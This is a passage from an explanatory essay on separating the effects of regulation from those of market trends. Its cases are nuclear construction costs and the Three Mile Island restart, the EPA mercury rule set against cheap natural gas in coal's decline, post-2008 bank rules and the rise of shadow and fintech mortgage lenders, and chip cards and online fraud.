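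Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, became more expensive between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work, about another 30% to research and design changes, and the remaining 40% or so to workers and sites performing worse for reasons not directly caused by any rule.

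The 30% is not the accident's share of the rise in the cost of reactors, because the calculation covers only the building's direct costs, which were 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. Four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with thicker walls. The split also depends on the researchers' judgment about why productivity fell. Because rules can lower morale or prompt a redesign without being counted in the safety share, about 30% is probably closer to a minimum for the influence of safety on this one building.

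### The restart of the undamaged reactor

The plant's other reactor, Unit 1, closed in 2019, when cheap natural gas was holding down the price of electricity, though its license ran until 2034. Demand for electricity has since started to grow quickly again, largely because of data centers. In 2024 the reactor's owner, Constellation, announced that it would restart Unit 1 after Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart*. The company renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center.

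Three Mile Island is one of three closed US plants that their owners are trying to revive. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that all three closed early largely because their power seemed too expensive, and that two now have contracts with technology companies willing to pay a premium. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began.

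The restarts are good evidence that demand matters, but they don't show much about whether utilities would have ordered new reactors in the 1980s. The owner of a closed reactor has already paid for construction, which is where costs rose most. Construction costs have remained a problem for new reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that the estimated cost of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went from $14 billion to $25 billion, and that the owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

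As of late 2026, Unit 1 is on course to restart but is not yet running. Constellation has a $1 billion federal loan, and World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reported in June that federal energy regulators had let the company transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia. In September the NRC completed its environmental review and found no significant impact. Constellation has also asked the NRC for an exemption and three license amendments that would let the reactor run until April 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The company expects to bring back 835 megawatts in 2027, and its chief executive has said this will happen in the second half of the year, according to American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. It plans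 to seek permission later to operate until 2054.

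## Mercury limits on US power plants and cheap natural gas

Cheap natural gas, which preceded the 2019 closure at Three Mile Island, did far more damage to coal than to nuclear power. US coal output fell 37% between 2008 and 2016, from 1,172 million to 739 million tons. In the middle of that decline, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants. Coal companies and many politicians blamed this rule and others like it, which they called a "war on coal", but most economists who studied the question blamed cheap gas. Researchers have been able to separate the shock from the trend better than they could for reactors because they have records for thousands of individual generating units.

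Burning coal releases mercury, which can damage children's nervous systems, along with arsenic, other metals and acid gases. EPA decided in 2000 that it should regulate these emissions. In 2008 a federal court struck down its first attempt, and environmental groups then sued over the delay. In an April 2010 settlement, EPA agreed to propose new limits by March 2011, and it finished the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in December 2011. Lawsuits set this timetable, so falling gas prices probably had little to do with when the rule arrived.

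Under the Clean Air Act, the limits had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12% of existing plants, and EPA could not consider cost in setting that minimum. Most existing coal plants could release no more than 1.2 pounds of mercury per trillion British thermal units (Btu) of heat in their coal. Owners had until April 2015 to comply. State authorities could give them another year, and EPA could add one more in limited circumstances.

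An owner could close the plant or comply by blowing powdered carbon into the exhaust to capture mercury, catching the dust in large fabric filters, and removing the acid gases with a scrubber or an injected powder. The powders cost money every year, but filters and scrubbers mostly required one large payment before the deadline.

Meanwhile, fracking was releasing large amounts of gas from shale. The average price that power plants paid for gas fell from $9.30 per million Btu in 2008 to $2.99 in 2016, while coal prices stayed fairly stable. When gas is cheap, gas plants take some of a coal plant's sales and lower the price it gets for the power it still sells. EIA's *Projected retirements of coal-fired power plants* (2012) explains that a gas plant is often the last one needed to meet demand, and its costs then set the wholesale price for everyone.

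### One plant at three gas prices

The numbers in this example are invented. A coal plant sells 2 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Coal and other running costs are $24 per megawatt-hour, and upkeep is another $10 million a year. The filters would cost $100 million, and the plant could run for ten more years. We ignore interest. A gas plant that burns 8 million Btu per megawatt-hour sets the price of electricity, so gas at $6 per million Btu gives a price of $48 per megawatt-hour.

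At that price the coal plant earns 2 million × ($48 − $24) − $10 million = $38 million a year, or $380 million over ten years, so its owner buys the filters. The table shows the same calculation for cheaper gas.

| Gas price per million Btu | Ten years' earnings before filters | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $380 million | Stays open | Stays open |
| $4 | $60 million | Stays open | Closes |
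| $3 | −$100 million | Closes | Closes |

The rule changes what happens to this plant only when gas costs between about $3.63 and $4.25. Above that range the plant can pay for filters, and below it the plant would close even without the rule. Each plant has its own range, so the number of closures a rule causes depends on how many plants' ranges include the gas price when the owners have to decide. Small plants are the most exposed because they spread the cost over less output. EPA expected the plants that closed because of the rule to average 129 megawatts, compared with 322 for the others.

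The rule's deadline also mattered because it forced owners to decide within a few years. Without the rule, an owner facing $4 gas could keep the plant running and wait to see whether gas became expensive again. Many owners made their decisions in 2011 and 2012, just as forecasts of gas prices were falling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for Coal in Electric Power and Industry*, owners were closing or mothballing even plants that they had modified extensively to meet EPA rules, because gas was cheap and they could not sell the power elsewhere.

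### The 92% and the 6%

Coglianese and colleagues attributed 92% of the fall in coal output to cheaper gas and 6% to environmental rules, using a different method for each estimate. For gas, they used monthly state data from 2002 to 2016 to relate coal's share of electricity to the price of coal relative to gas over the previous six months. They controlled for each state's seasonal pattern and for whether it was subject to particular air pollution rules or required utilities to buy renewable power. Gas prices fell by different amounts depending on pipelines and the distance to shale fields, which helped the researchers isolate the effect of price. They then calculated that the change in prices between 2008 and 2016 reduced the coal burned by power plants by 397 million tons, out of a total fall in coal output of 433 million tons.

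The mercury rule applied to every state at once, so the researchers could not estimate its effect by comparing states. They based the earlier estimate of 5.2 gigawatts on owners' closure plans. The plants in that estimate had burned about 6.4 million tons of coal a year, or 0.6% of national output in 2014. All environmental rules together account for 28 million tons. Most of the rest comes from a rule on pollution that drifts across state lines, and the estimated effect of that rule is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

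The standard error on the 92% is only 2.5 percentage points, which makes the figure look more certain than it is. The causes that the researchers measured predict that power plants would burn 85 million tons less coal in 2016 than they did, and this gap is three times the amount the researchers attribute to rules. Their equation also has no term for the combined effect of rules and gas prices, so the estimates cannot show whether the rules hurt coal more when gas was cheap. The 5.2 gigawatts includes only plans that owners had made by early 2012, so it leaves out any owner who gave up on filters in 2013.

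Even so, only a very large error would make the rules the main cause. Air pollution rules explain little of the fall in coal output before 2015, which had already reached 172 million tons by 2014.

### Why other studies give gas a smaller share

*Can Coal Make a Comeback?*, a 2017 Columbia University study by Houser, Bordoff and Marsters, attributed only about half of the decline in coal use to natural gas.

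| Share of coal's decline due to | Coglianese and colleagues | Houser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap natural gas | 92% | 49% |
| Weak electricity demand | 7% | 26% |
| Renewable energy | 2% | 18% |
| Environmental rules | 6% | Estimated separately |

The shares in the first column add up to more than 100% because other factors, including the unexplained 85 million tons, partly offset them. The second column leaves out nuclear power, which gets the remaining 8%.

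Much of the disagreement comes from the 2006 forecast that Houser and colleagues used as their baseline. Coal plants generated 46% less electricity in 2016 than it had predicted, partly because electricity demand, which was forecast to grow by 1.7% a year, was 16% lower than expected. Between 2008 and 2016, the years that Coglianese and colleagues compared, demand hardly changed. A mining company that borrowed money in 2006 to meet the forecast demand would learn more from Houser and colleagues' figures, because they measure the shortfall from the forecast rather than the decline from actual past levels.

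The two teams also mean different things by renewables. The 2% covers only state laws that require utilities to use renewable power, while the 18% covers the growth in renewable power beyond the 2006 forecast, whether from state laws, federal tax credits or cheaper wind turbines.

The Columbia method can't separate out the effect of environmental rules because it divides coal's lost market share among the fuels that gained. If a rule closes a coal plant and a gas plant replaces it, the method attributes the loss to gas. Houser and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of rules in two other ways. Adding up EPA's forecasts for the four rules in force before 2016 gave a 3.5% cut in coal output, compared with a total fall of 33% since 2011. Assuming that rules caused every coal plant closure from 2012 to 2015 gave 3.9%, or about an eighth of the total fall. They call the second estimate a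 reasonable upper bound, which it probably is for closures, but it leaves out any sales that surviving plants lost because the rules made them more expensive to run.

### Gas, wind and weak demand together

None of these shares shows how much of the decline came from several causes acting at once. In *A one-two punch*, Fell and Kaffine (2014) use an example market of four plants to explain how that can happen. Each plant can produce 100 megawatts, and customers need 350. Two plants burn coal and two burn gas, and the grid operator uses the cheapest first. At the start, both coal plants and the cheaper gas plant run at full power, and the other gas plant runs at half power.

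If gas becomes cheaper, the better gas plant moves ahead of the worse coal plant in the queue, but customers still need power from both, so coal output stays the same. If gas stays expensive and wind turbines add 100 megawatts, the wind replaces gas, and coal output again stays the same. With both cheap gas and wind, the wind, the better coal plant and the better gas plant supply 300 megawatts, and the worse coal plant runs at half power. Coal output falls by a quarter, and the entire drop is an interaction effect.

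Fell and Kaffine used daily records from coal plants in four regions between 2008 and 2013 to test whether gas prices and wind power changed each other's effect on coal plants. In the southern Plains, coal plants responded nearly three times as strongly to gas prices in 2013 as they would have with 2008 levels of wind power. In Texas, they responded about twice as strongly to wind as they would have at 2008 gas prices. The researchers found no significant interaction in the Midwest, which had fewer efficient gas plants to take over from coal.

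Fell and Kaffine (2018) concluded in the final version of *The Fall of Coal* that gas prices and wind together explain the vast majority of the decline. Fell said the changes were "driven largely by capitalism", as Shipman (2018) reported in *Natural gas prices, not 'war on coal'*. This goes a little far, because state laws and federal tax credits paid for part of the growth in wind. More importantly, the data are poor evidence about the mercury rule, because they end in 2013, more than a year before the rule's deadline, and cover how much plants ran, not whether they closed.

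Linn and McCormack (2019), in *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation*, studied power plant closures by simulating about 3,500 generating units in the eastern United States. They started from the government's 2005 forecasts for 2015, then replaced the forecasts of demand, wind power and gas prices with the actual values, first one at a time and then all at once.

| Simulated conditions in 2015 | Coal plant's yearly operating profit per megawatt | Coal capacity closed |
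|---|---|---|
| As forecast in 2005 | $320,000 | None |
| Actual (lower) demand | $220,000 | 1.1 gigawatts |
| Actual (higher) wind power | $290,000 | None |
| Actual (lower) gas prices | $90,000 | None |
| All three | $30,000 | 31.6 gigawatts |

Coal plants had been profitable enough to survive any one of these changes. Together, the changes used up nearly all the profit, and a tenth of the plants closed.

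The same simulation is one of the few real examples of the four situations in the earlier table of a hundred firms. Limits on nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from coal, closed no plants under the conditions forecast in 2005. When the limits were added to the three market changes, they closed 3.4 gigawatts of capacity. The mercury rule then closed another 5.6 gigawatts, and together the two rules account for about a fifth of closures in the model. Linn and McCormack did not simulate the mercury rule under the 2005 forecasts, so their results do not show how many plants it would have closed by itself.

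However, they estimate that cheap gas and weak demand cut the industry's yearly cost of meeting the nitrogen oxide limits from $2.9 billion to $0.4 billion, because plants that run less produce less pollution to remove. The same market changes made the limits more likely to shut plants that were already close to closing.

### EPA's forecast of closures

When EPA issued the mercury rule, it forecast that about 4.7 gigawatts of coal capacity, less than 2% of the total, would become uneconomic by 2015. The National Mining Association later counted about 59 gigawatts that had closed since 2012 or would close by the end of 2016. It argued that events had disproved the forecast, and that utilities' statements attributed virtually all the closures at least partly to EPA rules. But utilities had a reason to mention the rules, since it is easier to tell customers and workers that the government closed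 a plant than that the plant was losing money. "At least partly" could also include closures in which the rules played only a small role.

The two figures aren't directly comparable because EPA's 4.7 gigawatts is an estimate of closures caused by the rule, while the 59 gigawatts includes closures for any reason. EPA calculated its figure by running a model with and without the rule, keeping everything else the same. Later estimates of the rule's own effect, 5.2 gigawatts from Coglianese and colleagues and 5.6 from Linn and McCormack, are close to EPA's.

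EPA was badly wrong about what would happen without the rule. It projected that coal capacity would fall only from 317 gigawatts in 2010 to 310 in 2015. Houser and colleagues counted 34 gigawatts of closures between 2012 and 2015 alone, and the mining association counted 47. EPA also expected coal plants to generate 1,957 billion kilowatt-hours in 2015 with the rule in force, more than in 2009. They generated 1,240 billion in 2016. EPA expected gas plants to supply 18% of electricity in 2015, but they supplied 34% in 2016.

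These errors came mostly from the relative prices of gas and coal that EPA assumed. The agency cited expected prices as the main reason its model projected less gas generation in 2015 than in 2009. It also assumed that demand would grow about 1% a year, which already put 2015 demand 2% above the newest official projection. In a model with expensive gas, nearly every coal plant resembles the one in the first row of the invented example, and the rule closes few of them.

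A private forecast shows how much the gas price mattered. In *Potential Coal Plant Retirements*, Celebi, Graves and Russell (2012) updated their consulting firm the Brattle Group's December 2010 forecast of coal plant closures. The new forecast was about 25 gigawatts higher, even though EPA had made its rules milder than the firm had expected. Over the same period, the gas price that traders expected for 2015 had dropped from $5–6 to $4–5. The researchers then varied the rules and the gas price together.

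| Forecast coal closures by 2016, in gigawatts | Milder rules | Stricter rules | Added by stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas $1 more expensive than expected | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Gas as expected | 59 | 77 | 18 |
| Gas $1 cheaper than expected | 115 | 141 | 26 |

A $2 drop in the price of gas adds about 100 gigawatts of plant closures, while the stricter rules add 14 gigawatts when gas is expensive and 26 when it is cheap. The 12-gigawatt difference is the interaction effect. Relative to the closures already expected, however, the stricter rules matter less when gas is cheap, adding 23% compared with 67% when it is expensive. All the scenarios include some pollution rules, so the table cannot show what would have happened with none.

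If the mercury rule worked the same way, the gas price EPA assumed should have made its estimate of 4.7 gigawatts too low, and perhaps it did. The estimate from Coglianese and colleagues misses decisions after early 2012. Linn and McCormack's estimate covers only the East, but they assumed that owners installed all later filters because of the rule, which would make it too high. The true number could be several gigawatts above EPA's without changing the main conclusion that cheap gas caused many more plant closures than the rule did.

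The mining association's yearly figures suggest that the rule also affected when plants closed. Closures fell from 12.6 gigawatts in 2012 to 5.6 in 2014, then jumped to 20.7 in 2015, the year of the deadline. Lower prices also helped gas plants take a lot of business from coal in 2015, so the rule does not explain the whole jump. But some owners probably ran their plants until the last day they could without filters. Some of those plants would have closed a few years later anyway.

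### Whether a weaker industry gets stricter rules

*The Downward Political Spiral of a Declining Industry*, an essay on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that an industry's decline can lead to new rules as well as coincide with them. Regulation helps shrink a polluting industry, the smaller industry has less political influence, and the government can then regulate it further.

The essay gives several reasons to expect this in coal. The number of US coal miners fell from 180,000 in 1985 to 60,000 in 2015, partly because machines replaced them, and fewer miners eventually means fewer voters who care about mining. Utilities that have switched to gas have less reason to defend coal, and their trade associations become unreliable allies for the coal industry. The industry's own lobbying groups lose funding when coal companies go bankrupt. Gas and renewable energy companies, which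 gain from strict rules on coal, grow larger. The essay's main example of coal's former strength is a national climate bill that died in the Senate, partly because coal interests had weakened support even among Democrats.

If the argument is right, cheap gas helped cause later rules, so an analysis that lists gas and rules as separate causes understates the effect of gas. In that case, forecasters should also raise the probability of new rules as an industry declines.

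But an industry can apparently lose most of its workers and lobbyists and still have strong influence over politicians, at least when the losses fall on a few places. By May 2016, three of the four largest US coal companies had filed for bankruptcy. Donald Trump campaigned that year on a promise to revive the industry, and in early 2017 he signed a resolution that cancelled a rule protecting streams from mining and ordered agencies to review many other rules. In 2025 EPA proposed repealing its carbon dioxide limits on power plants. Hardship like that in Mingo County, West Virginia, can win an industry more sympathy than it had when it was rich. Mining had provided 17% of all jobs there in 2011, and the number of miners fell by more than two-thirds in less than five years.

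But political support may not be enough to save the plants. Houser and colleagues modeled a reversal of the environmental rules and found that it could stop the decline in coal use only if gas prices rose. Coal output returned to its 2013 level of just under a billion tons a year in their most optimistic scenario and fell to 600 million in their worst.

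## Bank rules after 2008 and online mortgage lending

The EPA's mercury rule made coal plants more expensive to run but did not apply to gas plants, so it helped gas power, which was already growing. After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators similarly tightened the rules on banks that made mortgages, but most of the new rules did not apply to other lenders, some of which were moving the whole loan application online.

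A shadow bank is a lender, such as an ordinary mortgage company, that takes no deposits. Most bank regulation exists to protect deposits, so it doesn't apply to shadow banks. A shadow bank raises money to make a loan and then sells the loan, usually within weeks. The main buyers include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies. Mortgages that meet their standards are called conforming loans. A fintech lender is a shadow bank that handles nearly the whole loan process online. Applicants to Quicken Loans, the best-known example, could get an approved loan at a fixed interest rate without talking to anyone, and met a loan officer only at the closing.

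In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that the shadow bank share of new US mortgages rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. The fintech lender share rose from about 3% to 12%. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which mostly go to people with lower incomes or weaker credit, the shadow bank share rose from about 45% to 75%.

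Part of this rise was a recovery. Before the crisis, shadow banks such as Countrywide made roughly 30% of the mortgages from the 20 largest lenders. Many relied on private investors to buy their riskier loans. When those investors stopped buying in 2007, many of the lenders went bankrupt or sold themselves to banks. In the depths of the recession, the shadow bank share among the 50 largest lenders was only about 15%. As with the 2006 coal forecast, the size of the change depends on the starting year.

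### Four new burdens on banks

Buchak and colleagues, who published their final version in 2018, studied four changes that fell mainly on banks.

Capital is the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors lose anything. New rules required banks to have more capital relative to their risky assets, and the average ratio rose from 22% in 2008 to 27% in 2015. A bank that keeps a mortgage needs capital to back it, while a shadow bank that sells the mortgage needs very little.

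The international Basel III standards also reduced the amount of mortgage servicing rights that banks could count toward their required capital. These rights let a lender collect a borrower's monthly payments for a fee, even after it sells the loan. US regulators finalized their version of the standards in 2013, and banks had to comply from January 2015.

Lawsuits over lending before the crisis also burdened banks. Of the large settlements that the researchers collected, 98% involved banks, largely because the shadow banks that had made the same kinds of loans no longer existed.

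Congress closed the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2011 and gave its work to stricter agencies. The office had supervised Countrywide and Washington Mutual, and it had advertised its leniency to attract more lenders.

### Counties with more exposed banks

The new rules were national, but they affected some banks more than others, and the mix of banks varied by county. The researchers used difference-in-differences to test whether shadow banks gained more in counties with more exposed banks. They weighted each bank by its share of the county's mortgage lending in 2008, before most of the changes. The last column of the table shows how many more percentage points shadow banks gained between 2008 and 2015 in a county whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The average gain was about 20 points.

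| Burden | Counties with high exposure | Extra gain for shadow banks |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | Banks raised their capital ratios a lot | 3.4 points |
| Servicing rights | Banks' capital in 2008 included many servicing rights | 1.9 points |
| Lawsuits | Banks paid large settlements | 2.0 points |
| Change of supervisor | The closed office had supervised much of the lending | 1.2 points |

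The timing supports the researchers' interpretation. In the counties most exposed to the change of supervisor, the shadow bank share jumped relative to other counties in 2011, when the office closed. In those most exposed to the servicing rule, it jumped in 2013, when the rule became final.

The capital result has a weakness, since banks may build up capital simply because few people want loans. The researchers therefore predicted each county's increase in capital from its banks' losses between 2006 and 2008, reasoning that banks with larger losses had more capital to rebuild. The effect estimated this way was even larger than the original estimate.

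The results for servicing rights and lawsuits are less certain, because the biggest banks had the most of both and may have retreated from mortgages for other reasons. In a May 2017 draft, Buchak and colleagues reported that the servicing effect nearly disappeared once they controlled for the share of big banks in a county. For a county with average exposure to lawsuits, the same control cut the extra gain for shadow banks from 6.5 points to 2.3.

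County comparisons also can't show how much of the national rise came from regulation, because the four burdens overlap, often at the same banks, and the comparisons leave out any effect that all counties shared. To divide up the national total, the researchers needed a model and evidence about prices to use in it.

### Why borrowers paid more online

Fintech lenders charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other shadow banks for similar conforming loans in the same area and quarter. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the premium on a $200,000 mortgage is about $300 in the first year. Fintech lenders also charged about 13 basis points more than banks, the same price difference as a 60-point gap in credit score.

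Fintech lenders gained customers while charging more, so they did not grow by passing on savings from automation. Borrowers probably valued the speed and convenience. Those with the highest credit scores paid a slightly larger premium. Among FHA borrowers, who tend to be more sensitive to price, fintech loans cost about 3 basis points less than those of other shadow banks, though the researchers could not control for credit scores in that comparison.

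Another possible explanation, which the researchers do not rule out, is that online lenders are better at charging more to people who don't shop around. The premium also shrinks when Quicken is excluded.

Ordinary shadow banks charged only about 3 basis points less than banks. If regulation had worked mainly by making bank loans more expensive, the gap should have been larger. The researchers conclude that the rules' main effect was to stop banks from making some loans.

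### How the model divides the growth

In the model, a borrower chooses among banks, ordinary shadow banks and fintech lenders. Each lender's score is its quality minus the product of its interest rate and borrowers' sensitivity to price. Lenders with higher scores get more borrowers, but no lender gets them all because tastes differ. Banks alone also have a lending factor, which is 1 in 2008. A factor of 0.8 means that a bank makes only 80% of the loans it would otherwise make at its score.

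The researchers set these numbers for every year from 2008 to 2015 so that the model matched the actual market:

1. They worked out borrowers' sensitivity to price from banks' profit margins, since thin margins suggest that borrowers are quick to switch.
2. They compared fintech lenders with ordinary shadow banks, which face the same rules. If fintech lenders charge more and still gain customers, the model raises their quality. By 2012 it had caught up with that of banks.
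3. They compared banks with ordinary shadow banks, and assumed that the difference in quality between these two had not changed since 2008. Any loss of business by banks that interest rates can't explain lowers the lending factor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that banks and ordinary shadow banks always charge the same rate. The average bank has four times the market share of the average ordinary shadow bank in 2008, and three times in 2015. The lending factor for 2015 is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and the model attributes the 25% reduction in banks' loans to regulation.

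The researchers then reran the years from 2008 to 2015 with the lending factor, fintech quality, or both frozen at their 2008 levels. With both frozen, shadow banks gained almost nothing. With only the lending factor changing, they gained about 12 points, or 60% of the actual rise of about 20. With only fintech quality changing, they gained about 6 points, or 30%. In that run fintech lenders gained 8.3 points, about 2 of which came from ordinary shadow banks.

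The main weakness is that the model has no direct measure of regulation, so the 60% includes anything else that made banks lend less than ordinary shadow banks, such as executives who had lost heavily on mortgages and wanted fewer of them. In their March 2017 draft, Buchak and colleagues acknowledged that changes in regulation and in banks' relative quality are "not separately identifiable" in the model. The timing is somewhat reassuring, because the lending factor rose slightly until 2010 and fell substantially only after 2011, as the new rules arrived.

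### Why the drafts gave different splits

The March 2017 draft attributed 55% of the 33-percentage-point rise in shadow banks' share of conforming loans to regulation and 35% to technology. It put their share of the whole market in 2007 at 14%, compared with about 30% in later versions, probably because it left out many small lenders. The May draft instead explained the 20-point rise in their share of the whole market. Its abstract still gave 55% and 35%, but its calculation gave about 70% for regulation and 25% for technology.

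The table shows each version's gain in percentage points. The last column uses the formula from the hundred-firm example. This calculation assumes that the model with both changes reproduces the actual rise. That should be roughly true, because the researchers fitted the model to the market.

| Version | Actual rise | Neither change | Regulation only | Technology only | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
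| March 2017 | 33 | 3 | 18.2 | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| May 2017 | 20 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| 2018 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

About 6 points of the growth, or almost a fifth, needed both changes. The March percentages leave out this interaction. With another 10% for the run with neither change, they add up to 100%, but only because the sum counts the 3 points that would have happened anyway three times, once in each run. The draft mentioned only 1.5 points of interaction, among fintech lenders.

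The 2018 version describes its last 2 points as unexplained by the model. They are probably an interaction effect too, though the numbers are so rounded that the true figure could easily be 1 or 3. Summaries tend to omit these points. ABFER's *Technological Disruption of Modern Financial Intermediation* (2022), a digest of a professor's talk, attributes two-thirds to regulation and one-third to technology, which are the shares for 12 and 6 points when the other 2 are left out.

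### If regulation and technology reinforced each other

Because the interaction effect is only 2 points, the order of counting matters little. Regulation accounts for 60% of the growth if counted first and 70% if counted second. The March numbers give a wider range, from 46% to 65%.

These ranges account for both changes affecting the same borrowers, but not for the possibility that one change caused part of the other. Senior bankers told the researchers that they hesitated to automate lending partly because of old computer systems and partly because they feared regulators' scrutiny after the "robo-signing" scandals, in which bank staff had signed foreclosure documents without checking them. The researchers found no fintech lender among the largest banks. If regulation helped keep banks offline, some of the growth that the model attributes to technology was due to both regulation and technology.

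Banks' retreat may also have made it more profitable to build online lending systems, much as the end of the bracero program seems to have encouraged inventors of harvesting machines. The model takes improvements in fintech quality as given, so it would also attribute this effect to technology. Both problems would make regulation's share of the shift too small, while the reasons for banks' retreat that the model leaves out would make it too large. A share between half and three-quarters seems reasonable. Repealing the rules probably would not reverse the shift by the same amount, because the online systems now exist.

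### Where the banks' customers went

When a rule covers only one class of firm, business moves to firms outside the rule, and slower trends help decide which of those firms gain. In the model, regulation alone moved 12 points of market share, about 11 to ordinary shadow banks and only 1 to fintech lenders, which were still small and less attractive to borrowers in 2008. As online lending improved, fintech lenders took a much larger share of the market outside the banks.

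Personal loans are a more direct example. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019), a lecture by one of the four researchers, describes a study of an accounting change that, starting in 2011, made banks put many consumer loans back on their books. Banks tightened their lending, and applications to online lenders that match borrowers with investors rose by about 25% in the counties where the change affected more banks.

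But shadow banks can replace banks only where someone else will provide the money. Between 2007 and 2015, banks still held about 31% of their mortgages at the end of the year they made them, while shadow banks held at most 7.5%. By 2015, nearly 80% of fintech loans had some form of government guarantee. Shadow banks find it much harder to make large or unusual mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac won't buy, now that most private investors have left. Even for ordinary mortgages, shadow banks made up only part of the fall in bank lending in counties where banks built up capital, according to the May 2017 draft.

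Seru therefore argues that regulators should estimate the effect of a bank rule on banks and shadow banks together. Forecasters who look only at banks would expect higher capital requirements to cut lending and miss the loans that move to shadow banks. How many loans move depends on the market, because shadow banks compete with banks only in some markets.

Tighter bank rules may shift little business to online firms when the technology is missing. European regulators also raised capital requirements and tightened other rules, but Seru found that online firms had taken little business from retail banks by 2019. This was partly because banks controlled the customer transaction records that online firms needed to offer many services. Lending and investment outside banks still grew a lot in Europe, mostly through investment funds and other financial institutions.

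The researchers leave open whether the shift made the financial system safer. Shadow banks don't put insured deposits at risk, but they depend heavily on government guarantees of the loans they sell.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Shadow banks have continued to gain mortgage market share. MBA Newslink's *The Mortgage Market Is Growing. Don't Confuse That With Recovery* reports that independent mortgage companies made 57.8% of US mortgage loans in 2025, up from 55.9% the year before. Ivey (2025), in *Large Lenders, Nonbanks Increase Market Share in 1Q*, counted differently and put the nonbank share at 65.2% in 2024 and 66.4% in early 2025. Independent mortgage companies' share of the FHA market rose from 57% in 2010 to 90% in 2025, according to a trade association's figures in HousingWire.

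The effect of the bank rules has not faded the way the effect of buying new cotton machinery early would. But the later growth can't be attributed to the rules alone, because lenders also kept improving their technology and nobody has extended the 2018 calculation to these years.

There are small signs that the shift toward mortgage companies may be slowing. Tomo's *Nonbank Lenders Originate Two-Thirds of All U.S. Mortgages. Here’s Why*, a mortgage lender's blog post that cites a community group's count, reports that mortgage companies' share of home purchase loans fell from 66.1% in 2024 to 64.2% in 2025, the first fall since 2016. One year of data is not enough to show that the shift has reversed.

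According to S&P Global's *Top mortgage lenders post big gains in 2025 as originations grow* (2026), the two largest lenders in 2025 were UWM, with 6.83% of the market, and Rocket, the former Quicken Loans, with 4.83%. JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank lender, had 2.75%. UWM reaches borrowers through independent mortgage brokers, so a lender could win the business that banks gave up without putting the whole application online.

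## Chip payment cards and the growth of online shopping

A security rule can move crime to places the rule does not cover, much as stricter bank rules moved mortgages to lenders outside those rules. In October 2015, Visa, Mastercard and the other US card networks changed who pays for counterfeit card fraud, which gave shops a reason to accept chip cards. A chip protects a payment in a shop but not online, and Americans were already doing more of their shopping online every year. Online fraud then rose, and many people blamed the chips.

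### How thieves copy a card

A magnetic stripe holds the card's account number and a verification code that never changes. A thief who steals this data can write it onto another card's stripe, and the bank will receive a correct code. Sullivan explains in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* that this takes only a computer and a device that reads and writes stripes. Prepaid gift cards are convenient for this because they don't carry a name.

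A chip produces a new code for every payment by combining the card's details with a serial number or other data specific to that payment, then scrambling them with a secret key. The bank does the same calculation and checks that nobody has used the code before. A thief who records one payment can't reuse its code, and can't produce the next one without the key.

An online shopper types in the card number, the expiry date and sometimes the code printed on the card. The chip isn't used, so a stolen number is as useful online as it was before chip cards. Most chip cards also kept a magnetic stripe so that they would work in shops without chip terminals, and thieves could still copy the stripe.

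### The Target breach and the 2015 rule

In late 2013, hackers broke into the cashier system of the retailer Target and exposed 40 million debit and credit cards. Sullivan (2014) gives this number in *Controlling Security Risk and Fraud in Payment Systems* without naming Target. The card networks had already announced the October 2015 date in 2011 and 2012, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, so the breach didn't cause the 2015 rule. But *A Chip Off the Old Block* describes how the breaches at Target, Michaels and Home Depot drew a lot of attention from the public and regulators. This attention probably made it harder for banks and shops to delay the switch to chip cards.

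The government contributed mainly as a customer. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13681* (2014) required federal agencies to move their cards and payment terminals to more secure technology, including chips with PINs, as soon as possible. It did not apply to private shops or banks, most of which let credit card customers sign instead of entering a PIN.

It is reasonable to treat the 2015 rule as a regulatory shock because it took effect on a set date and changed what firms had to pay for. Strictly, it was not one, since private companies wrote it. Before the rule, the bank that issued a card usually paid for fraud in shops. The table shows who generally paid for counterfeit fraud afterwards.

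| | Shop has a chip terminal | Shop has no chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank has issued a chip card | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| Bank has issued only a stripe card | Bank pays | Bank pays |

The rule left online fraud alone. Online sellers generally paid for it before 2015 and went on paying afterwards.

### What happened in Britain

Americans had reason to expect online fraud to rise, because it had risen in Britain. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs between October 2003 and early 2006. Sullivan reports that fraud on internet, mail and telephone orders, known as remote fraud, grew from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008. Losses from counterfeit cards also grew, from £97 million to £170 million, because thieves copied the cards' magnetic stripes and used the copies abroad.

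Both kinds of fraud fell after 2008. Shops and cash machines in the rest of Europe had started accepting chip cards, and more British online sellers were using 3D Secure, a system that makes the shopper prove their identity to the bank. In one survey, a quarter of sellers accepted it in 2007 and at least 59% did in 2011.

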